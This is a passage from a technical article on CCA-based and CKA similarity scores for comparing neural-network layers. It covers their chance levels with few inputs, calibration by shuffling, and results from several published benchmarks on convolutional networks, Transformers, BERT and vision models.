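If p1 + p2 is larger than n − 1, the two subspaces must intersect, and at least p1 + p2 − (n − 1) of the canonical correlations are exactly 1. On 1,000 inputs, two layers of 512 neurons have at least 25 perfect correlations. If the larger layer has n − 1 linearly independent neurons, it spans every centred pattern over the inputs, so all the correlations are 1.

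Kornblith and colleagues prove that every score with the same invariance fails in this situation. Their Theorem 1 states that if X and Y are n × p matrices of rank n, and a score s stays the same when an invertible linear map is applied to its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every third layer Z. The score therefore can't distinguish X from Y.

The proof constructs a map that turns X into Y:

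1. A matrix of rank n has at least n columns, so p ≥ n. The rows of X are n independent vectors in a p-dimensional space.
2. Add p − n rows to X that form a basis for the directions at right angles to all of its rows. The result, X′, is a square matrix with independent rows, so it has an inverse. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This is a product of invertible matrices, so it is invertible too, and X′A = Y′.
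4. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y. By invariance, s(Y, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z).

The theorem as stated doesn't apply to centred data, and Kornblith and colleagues centre their matrices. Each column of a centred matrix sums to zero, so the matrix has rank at most n − 1. We can fix this by leaving out the last row of X and of Y, so that the remaining n − 1 rows are independent, and constructing A from those. The omitted row of each matrix is minus the sum of the others, so A maps it correctly too. The theorem then applies once there are n − 1 neurons, which matches the last row of the first table.

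If we remove the cat by night from the running example, three photographs remain. The centred patterns over three photographs form a plane, and each of the layers X, Y and Y′ spans the whole plane. Every canonical correlation between any two of these layers therefore becomes 1, even though Y′ places the photographs quite differently from X and Y.

Weighting the correlations differently, as PWCCA does, cannot help, because any weighted average of ones is 1.

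The theorem applies only to layers with at least as many neurons as inputs, so it is a less serious problem when we can get more inputs. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are images in the training set, and they find it unnatural for a score to need more examples than training did. This is a strong objection to treating every position in a convolutional layer as a neuron, but a much weaker one to comparing layers of 512 neurons when 50,000 images are available.

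The theorem doesn't apply to linear CKA, which isn't invariant to all invertible linear maps, but linear CKA has a chance level too. For n inputs and two unrelated layers, each with p uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, this level is about p/(n + p). With 512 neurons and 2,000 inputs it is 0.20, not much lower than the 0.26 for mean squared CCA. Gröger and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, linear CKA between two partly related Gaussian layers approaches 1 as the layers get wider. The problem is usually milder in trained networks because a few large components carry most of the variance, which makes the effective number of neurons smaller.

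### Ways to lower the chance level

The simplest remedy is to use more inputs. Keeping the chance level of mean squared CCA at 0.05 takes about 20 inputs per neuron in the larger layer, the ratio in the SVCCA tutorial's example. For layers of equal width, the chance level of mean CCA is roughly 0.85·√(p/n), so lowering it to 0.05 takes nearly 300 inputs per neuron. More inputs require more computation, and small data sets may not have enough. In one comparison of architectures, Kornblith and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 training images rather than the smaller test set to help the CCA-based methods.

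CCA results also become less reproducible when there are few inputs. *Comparison of Canonical Correlation and Partial Least Squares analyses* (2021) repeated its analysis on samples of different sizes. Partial least squares is a related method that maximises covariance instead of correlation, so it doesn't need whitening. With samples of 500 and 250, CCA's singular values were much less reproducible than those from partial least squares. With samples of 50 and 20, CCA could not run because the covariance matrix had no inverse. Strong correlations among variables within one set made the instability worse.

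Another remedy is to reduce the number of neurons. The convolutional layer in the earlier example has 16,384 neurons if each position counts separately, so a chance level of 0.05 would require about 330,000 images. Averaging each channel over its positions leaves 64 neurons and reduces the requirement to about 1,300 images, but discards all spatial detail. Treating positions as extra inputs keeps more detail, but neighbouring positions usually have similar activations, so 256 positions provide less information than 256 independent inputs.

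Truncation, as in SVCCA, replaces the number of neurons in the formula with the number of directions kept. Keeping 20 directions at 10,000 inputs gives a chance level of 0.002 for mean squared CCA and 0.04 for mean CCA, which matches the tutorial's random baseline. Truncation also loses whatever information the discarded directions contained. A threshold of 99% of the variance does little to lower the chance level when a layer spreads its variance evenly, because it then keeps nearly every direction.

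Ridge regularisation has a similar but more gradual effect. The ridge constant κ multiplies each component's contribution by λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), and the sum of these fractions acts as an effective number of neurons. If λᵢ is far above κ for 50 components and far below it for the other 462, the chance level is close to that of a 50-neuron layer. The drawback, as before, is that the result depends on the choice of κ. Sparse CCA instead restricts the sums to a few neurons, which fits poorly with the evidence that networks spread their directions over many neurons.

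With held-out inputs, we find the weights w and s on one part of the data and measure the correlation between Xw and Ys on the rest. Chance agreements don't carry over to new inputs, so the correlations between unrelated layers average about zero. But this method tends to underestimate the true correlation, because it leaves fewer inputs for estimating the weights, and errors in the weights lower the held-out correlation. In the example where the highest true correlation between any pair of weighted sums is 0.7, the held-out value therefore averages below 0.7, whereas ordinary CCA reports 0.89 with 2,000 inputs. Reporting both values would show roughly how much the number of inputs affects the result.

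### Calibrating a score with shuffled inputs

Instead of lowering the chance level, we can measure it and correct the score. Gröger and colleagues do this by shuffling, for any similarity score with a maximum of 1:

1. Compute the score s between X and Y.
2. Put the rows of Y in random order and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores from low to high and take the 191st as the threshold τ, which corresponds to a 5% significance level.
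4. Report the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below the threshold.

If two layers are unrelated, the calibrated score is positive at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of their activations. This holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. When the inputs are positions within images or tokens within sentences, the shuffle has to preserve the grouping by image or sentence, for example by moving whole images.

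In the SVCCA tutorial's example, the mean CCA score was 0.41. If shuffled layers score about 0.19, as random numbers did in that example, the calibrated score is (0.41 − 0.19)/(1 − 0.19) = 0.27. Calibration lowers the SVCCA score with 20 directions only from 0.73 to 0.72, because its chance level is just 0.04.

A calibrated score is better for detecting a relationship than for estimating its strength. In the example with a true correlation of 0.7 and 2,000 inputs, the largest measured correlation is 0.89 and its threshold is about 0.87, so the calibrated value is only about 0.1. When the layers share few directions, Bykhovskaya and Gorin can recover the true correlation by solving their formula. Neither approach works when a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs. Every shuffled CCA score is then 1, and the calibrated score is 0/0.

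Shuffling also takes more computation for CCA than for CKA. CKA can compute the similarities between inputs once and relabel them for each shuffle, so 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA need a new matrix decomposition for each shuffle. For mean squared CCA, the formula p2/(n − 1) gives the average shuffled score without any shuffling, but it doesn't give the threshold.

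Searching for the best match among many layers raises the chance level further. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 layer pairs, and the highest of 144 chance scores is higher than their average. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to all the layers of one network and find the highest score again. They repeat this with different shuffles and set the threshold from the resulting maxima. In a test with unrelated synthetic networks, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores, while calibrating the maximum itself did not.

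### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues first tested calibration on unrelated random layers with 128 to 2,048 neurons and 128 to 4,096 inputs. It brought every score they tried, including CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA, down to about zero, whether the activations were normally distributed or came from distributions with more extreme values.

Without calibration, PWCCA rose towards its maximum once the layers had about as many neurons as there were inputs. Uncalibrated mean CCA peaked at that point, then fell in proportion to n/p, the ratio of inputs to neurons, as the layers got wider. This fall seems to come from the denominator, since mean CCA divides n − 1 perfect correlations by p neurons. Uncalibrated SVCCA barely changed with width because the experiment kept a small, fixed number of directions, so this result doesn't extend to SVCCA with a 99% threshold.

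Gröger and colleagues then turned to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Following the original experiment, Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 pairs of images and texts, using the best-matching layers of each pair of models. The models came from three language families and five vision families. The ratio of neurons to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, and many layers were wide enough that plain CCA was useless by Theorem 1.

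For each score, they measured how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Unbiased CKA already corrects for part of the chance level. Mutual nearest neighbours measures what share of each input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. Its chance level is only about 10/1,023, however wide the layers are.

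SVCCA also lost its upward trend after calibration. Gröger and colleagues show this in a plot for one family of vision models but give no correlation for it, and they report no trend for PWCCA.

They conclude that larger models are increasingly similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in overall geometry. The evidence for the second part is mixed, since correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 still show a trend, though a weaker one. Under CKA, all 204 pairs of models were still more similar than chance at the 5% level. After calibration, vision and language models were therefore still similar, but there was much less evidence that the similarity grows with capability.

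## Tests of whether CCA scores tell layers and networks apart

Researchers test similarity scores by constructing cases where there is good reason to expect one pair of layers to be more alike than another, then counting how often that pair gets the higher score. They rely on such cases because nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks. CCA does badly in some of these tests and well in others.

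### Matching layers between separately trained networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of each copy, they found the most similar layer in every other copy. They measured accuracy as how often that layer was at the same depth. They left out the logits, so each layer had nine candidates, and choosing the same candidate every time would give 11.1% accuracy.

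| Score | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| R² of linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without normalisation | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

CKA could not have matched 99.3% of the layers unless layers at the same depth had something in common that the other layers lacked. The other scores' failures are therefore informative, because there was a similarity to detect. But this similarity could come partly from the architecture, since layers at the same depth also have the same resolution and number of channels. Kornblith and colleagues plot CKA between untrained networks but don't report matching accuracy for them.

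They repeated the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German. The part of each network that reads the English text has 12 sublayers, which alternate between attention and feed-forward processing, so random guessing would give 8.3%. They recorded activations for 75,804 tokens at four points in each sublayer:

| Score | After layer normalisation | After rescaling each neuron | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding the residual |
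|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 85.3% | 85.3% | 94.9% | 90.9% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 78.2% | 83.0% | 89.5% | 75.9% |
| PWCCA | 88.5% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| R² of linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |

Here every score passes at almost every point, and PWCCA does better than linear CKA at three of the four. The gap between 1.4% and 99.3% therefore applies to one small convolutional network, not to CCA and CKA in general.

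The second column also shows that CCA loses useful information by ignoring scale. Rescaling each neuron is an invertible linear map, so it doesn't change mean CCA's accuracy. Linear CKA's accuracy improves from 78.6% to 95.6%, which means that the sizes of the neurons' activations help to identify a sublayer.

### Layer width as a possible explanation

Kornblith and colleagues don't explain why CCA fails on the convolutional networks and passes on the Transformers. One plausible reason, which is an inference from their set-up, is that the Transformer layers all have the same width while the convolutional layers differ greatly, because their grids shrink with depth. If we count every position in every channel as a neuron, the nine layers have these widths:

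| Layers | Neurons | Chance level of mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 16,384 | 0.33 |
| 3 to 5 | 8,192 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.08 |
| 7 and 8 | 2,304 | 0.05 |
| 9 (average pooling) | 64 | 0.001 |

The last column assumes the 50,000 training images and a comparison with a layer of the same width or narrower. Of the two layers' widths, only the larger affects the chance score, so layer 8 would score 0.05 by chance with its counterpart in another network but 0.33 with either of the first two layers.

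Narrow layers can also score high, for a different reason. A comparison with the pooling layer averages only 64 correlations, and the pooling layer's directions are probably among the easiest to reproduce from other layers because they feed straight into the class scores. A layer's width can therefore affect its score more than its depth does. PWCCA's accuracy of 11.1% is exactly what would result if one layer scored highest in every comparison. Mean CCA was even less accurate, so its errors must be systematic.

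Neither effect can arise between Transformer layers of equal width. Kornblith and colleagues don't state the width, but even with 1,024 neurons per layer, the chance level would be only 0.014 for 75,804 tokens, if we treat the tokens as independent.

Width may not be the whole explanation. Lower SVCCA thresholds keep fewer directions and so reduce the chance level, yet none of the thresholds that Kornblith and colleagues tried revealed the layer structure. But keeping a fixed share of the variance doesn't make the layers equally wide, and the two experiments also differ in task, data and architecture. A simple control would be to average each channel over its positions before running CCA, which would leave at most 64 neurons per layer, but Kornblith and colleagues don't report doing this.

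### Random starts and deleted components in BERT

Ding and colleagues set two requirements for a good distance. It should be small between networks that differ only in their random initialization, which they call specificity, and large when a layer has lost information that affects accuracy, which they call sensitivity.

One test of specificity used five pairs of BERT models pre-trained from different random seeds, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. It compared every layer of one model with every layer of both models and averaged the results over the pairs. Under PWCCA, layer 7 was further from layer 7 of the other model than from any layer of its own model. Linear CKA did better: layer 7 was closer to layer 7 of the other model than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes distance separated layers only once they were four or five layers apart.

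This is compatible with the Transformer results above, where PWCCA matched 87% to 96% of the sublayers, because the two tests ranked different sets of layers. Kornblith and colleagues ranked only the layers of the other network, whereas Ding and colleagues also included the layers of the same network. For example, suppose layer 7 has a PWCCA distance of 0.1 to 0.3 from the other layers of its own network, 0.4 from its counterpart in the other network, and at least 0.45 from every other layer of that network. PWCCA then matches layer 7 correctly when only the other network's layers are ranked, even though every layer of its own network is closer than its counterpart. If a different random start adds a similar distance to every comparison between networks, it doesn't affect the ranking of the other network's layers.

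The sensitivity test is the one described earlier, in which Ding and colleagues deleted the smallest principal components of BERT's last layer until the distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between two random starts. PWCCA and Procrustes distance reached this threshold sooner than linear CKA, when the linear classifier of film reviews had lost less of its original 80% accuracy:

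| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeds the threshold | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA was the most sensitive of the three, even though it had to exceed a large distance between random starts. This result depends on how the calculation treats deleted components. The remaining components span part of the original subspace, so all their canonical correlations with the original layer are 1. Averaging only these correlations would give a distance of zero however many components were deleted, making PWCCA completely insensitive in this test. Ding and colleagues must therefore have counted each deleted direction as a correlation of zero.

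### Why specificity and sensitivity conflict

A small example shows why the measure that does worst in one test can do best in the other. Suppose a layer has one strong neuron of length 10 and k weak neurons of length 1, all uncorrelated. Its counterpart in another network matches the strong neuron exactly and each weak neuron with a correlation of 0.6. A neighbouring layer in the same network matches every weak neuron exactly and the strong one with a correlation of 0.6.

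Under PWCCA, the layer's similarity to its counterpart is (10 + 0.6k)/(10 + k), and its similarity to the neighbour is (6 + k)/(10 + k). The neighbour is more similar once k is greater than 10. The other scores have different tipping points:

| Score | The neighbour is more similar when k is greater than |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 |
| PWCCA | 10 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 |
| Linear CKA | 10,000 |

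A BERT layer could hold at most 767 weak neurons beside one strong neuron, and with that many, only linear CKA would place the counterpart closer. PWCCA, Procrustes and linear CKA come in the same order here as in the specificity test. This order also agrees with the sensitivity test, because a measure that gives more weight to weak directions responds sooner when they disappear.

The example assumes that layers of one network share their weak directions but separate networks do not. Ding and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that random initialization adds noise mainly to the unimportant components, which layers within one network preserve more easily. Whether CCA's sensitivity to these components is a fault depends on whether they affect what the network does.

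### Do differences between training runs affect behaviour?

Ding and colleagues tested whether distances between many versions of a layer matched differences in accuracy. They took the version with the highest accuracy as the reference, measured how far the others were from it, and calculated the rank correlation between these distances and the gaps in accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that versions further from the reference always had a larger gap.

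| What varied | Accuracy measured on | PWCCA | Procrustes | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | Question answering (linear classifier) | 0.763 | 0.862 | 0.876 |
| Pre-training seed and layer | Sentiment (linear classifier) | 0.829 | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Pre-training seed and deleted components | Sentiment (linear classifier) | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.568 | 0.551 | 0.462 |
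| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.204 | 0.243 | 0.227 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.031 | 0.071 | 0.122 |

The first three rows confirm the results of the simpler tests. PWCCA does worst when layers differ mainly in depth and best when they differ mainly in missing components.

The fourth row is the best evidence that CCA's sensitivity to random starts can be useful. It covers 100 models fine-tuned from a single pre-trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share many words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Ding and colleagues calculated the distances on ordinary sentences only, yet PWCCA partly predicted how the models would behave on these pairs.

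PWCCA's advantage over CKA depended on the layer. CKA was slightly ahead at layers 6 and 7, but at the last layer its correlation was 0.192, compared with 0.574 for PWCCA. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA's lead over both Procrustes and CKA was statistically significant.

Plain mean CCA averaged 0.58 over the 12 layers, slightly above PWCCA's 0.568, so PWCCA's weights were not the source of this advantage. Ding and colleagues write that PWCCA performs far better than the plain averages, but their layer-by-layer results support this clearly only for the deleted components, where mean CCA averaged 0.75. For the question-answering classifier, they list 0.849 for mean CCA, well above PWCCA's 0.763. They give the 0.849 a p-value of 1, which doesn't fit such a strong correlation and suggests a sign error in the calculation.

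The advantage ends in the last two rows. Ding and colleagues combined each of ten pre-training seeds with each of ten fine-tuning seeds, and no measure predicted accuracy well. They suggest that this is because these accuracies vary less, or because it is harder to account for two sources of variation at once.

A third possibility is that weak directions are comparable only between networks with a common origin. Models fine-tuned from the same BERT start with the same weak directions, so a change in one of those directions may reflect something the model learned. Separately pre-trained models start with different weak directions, which could hide the differences that matter. Ding and colleagues do not test this explanation.

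### Six tests on graphs, text and images

The 2025 version of *ReSi* extends this approach to 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Its six tests cover:

- **Accuracy:** whether networks with different accuracy have less similar representations.
- **Outputs:** whether networks that give different predictions for individual inputs have less similar representations.
- **Label randomisation:** whether networks trained with the same share of random labels are more alike than networks trained with different shares.
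- **Shortcuts:** whether a score separates networks that rely on an artificial clue, such as a coloured dot that reveals an image's class, from networks that don't.
- **Augmentation:** whether a score separates networks trained on differently altered inputs, such as images with more or less noise.
- **Layer order:** whether layers of one network are less similar the further apart they are.

The label randomisation, shortcut and augmentation tests compare groups of networks. They would mean little if the groups behaved alike, so the benchmark's creators removed groups that did not clearly differ in accuracy. All the tests except the layer-order test use the last hidden layer.

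No measure did best everywhere. Linear CKA ranked first on text, eighth on images and 11th on graphs. The two CCA-based measures, SVCCA and PWCCA, performed worse overall than measures based on aligning the layers, on similarities between pairs of inputs, or on nearest neighbours. The benchmark doesn't include plain mean CCA.

The table gives scores from three of the tests for one network in each domain. GraphSAGE classifies photographs in a graph of related images, BERT classifies film reviews, and ResNet18 classifies photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

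| Test | Network | PWCCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label randomisation | GraphSAGE | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| | BERT | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| | ResNet18 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Shortcuts | GraphSAGE | 0.43 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | BERT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| | ResNet18 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer order | GraphSAGE | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
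| | BERT | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| | ResNet18 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

For label randomisation and shortcuts, the figure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. With three groups of five networks, 30 of the 105 pairs are from the same group, so random scores would give about 0.29. For layer order, the figure is the rank correlation between how similar two layers are and how close they are in the network.

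### Where SVCCA and PWCCA diverge

SVCCA separates networks with different labels better than PWCCA in all three examples, while PWCCA orders the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT perfectly and SVCCA does not. Weak directions could explain both results. Within one network, many weak directions carry over from layer to layer and disappear gradually, so including them helps to order the layers. Between separately trained networks, weak directions mostly add noise, and SVCCA removes them.

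For BERT, part of the gap in label randomisation comes from having too few inputs. The validation set of film reviews has only 872 sentences and each layer has 768 neurons, so at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations between any two full-rank layers are exactly 1, whatever labels the networks learned. On a second text dataset with nearly 10,000 sentence pairs, PWCCA scored 0.65 and SVCCA 0.69. PWCCA's score of 0.27 on the film reviews is therefore weak evidence against its weighting.

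Too few inputs can also produce a perfect result. Besides the rank correlation, *ReSi* reports how often layers further apart are no more similar than layers between them. Ties count as passes, so a measure that gives every pair the same score passes every time. That is probably why PWCCA has a perfect 1.00 but no defined rank correlation on the film reviews for SmolLM2, a language model whose layers have more neurons than there are sentences.

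The label-randomisation result reverses in vision Transformers. On ImageNet images, PWCCA scored 1.00 and 0.89 for two sizes of vision Transformer, while SVCCA scored 0.42 and 0.46. These networks started from pre-trained weights, whereas the convolutional networks started from random ones. This fits the idea that weak directions are informative between networks with a common origin, but the results for the language model ALBERT do not. All its fine-tuned copies also started from one pre-trained model, yet on the larger text dataset PWCCA scored 0.50 and SVCCA scored 0.68.

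Removing weak directions does not always help. In the shortcut results for ResNet18, SVCCA scored 0.55, far below the other three measures. The benchmark fixed SVCCA's threshold at 99% of the variance, so it doesn't show whether another threshold would have helped.

The layer-order result for ResNet18 resembles the result of the matching test on convolutional networks. PWCCA orders the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT perfectly, and the inner layers within each network are equally wide. It scores only 0.11 on ResNet18, whose layers differ in width. This gives some support to the explanation based on width, but the data were also laid out differently. For measures that need more inputs than neurons, the benchmark paper treats positions as inputs and keeps only every 49th row, which it calls suboptimal.

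PWCCA also often fails to return a score. In the label-randomisation test on CIFAR-100, it returned scores for only two of the seven architectures because of numerical errors. In the graph tests, the reference code produced negative eigenvalues for a covariance matrix, which should have none, and then tried to take their square roots.

### Telling families of vision models apart

Wu and colleagues tested whether similarity scores could recognise families of models. They compared 35 vision models that had all learned from the same ImageNet images but differed in architecture and in whether they had used labels. For example, supervised convolutional networks formed one family and self-supervised Transformers another. For each score, they measured the separation between families as

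d′ = (mean within families − mean between families) / √((variance within + variance between)/2)

A d′ of 1 means that the two means are about one standard deviation apart. If the scores were normally distributed, d′ would also determine how often a pair from the same family scores higher than a pair from different families, as the last column shows:

| Score | d′ | Same-family pair scores higher |
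|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | 3.95 | 99.7% |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 | 99.7% |
| Soft matching of single neurons | 3.59 | 99.4% |
| Procrustes | 2.96 | 98% |
| Linear regression | 2.09 | 93% |
| PWCCA | 1.55 | 86% |
| SVCCA | 1.02 | 76% |

Among the scores that fit a map between two models, separation fell as the map became more flexible, from neuron matching to rotations to arbitrary linear maps. CCA allows arbitrary linear maps on both sides and had the lowest separation, which fits this pattern. Combining all the scores raised d′ to 12.42, which suggests that they contain complementary information, although simply averaging them did not raise it.

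Wu and colleagues' version of PWCCA weights each canonical variable by the sum of its absolute values, rather than by its dot products with the individual neurons as Morcos and colleagues proposed. This version is probably close to plain mean CCA, so its score is weak evidence about the original weighting. Wu and colleagues also left SVCCA and PWCCA out of a similar test on recordings from human visual cortex, because the recordings had so many measurement points relative to the number of images that both scores were too high.

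Weak separation may also be correct. Two model families might arrange images differently but make much the same information available to a linear readout. They should then be similar under a score that ignores the arrangement. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility and leave open whether the weak separation comes from the models or from the methods.
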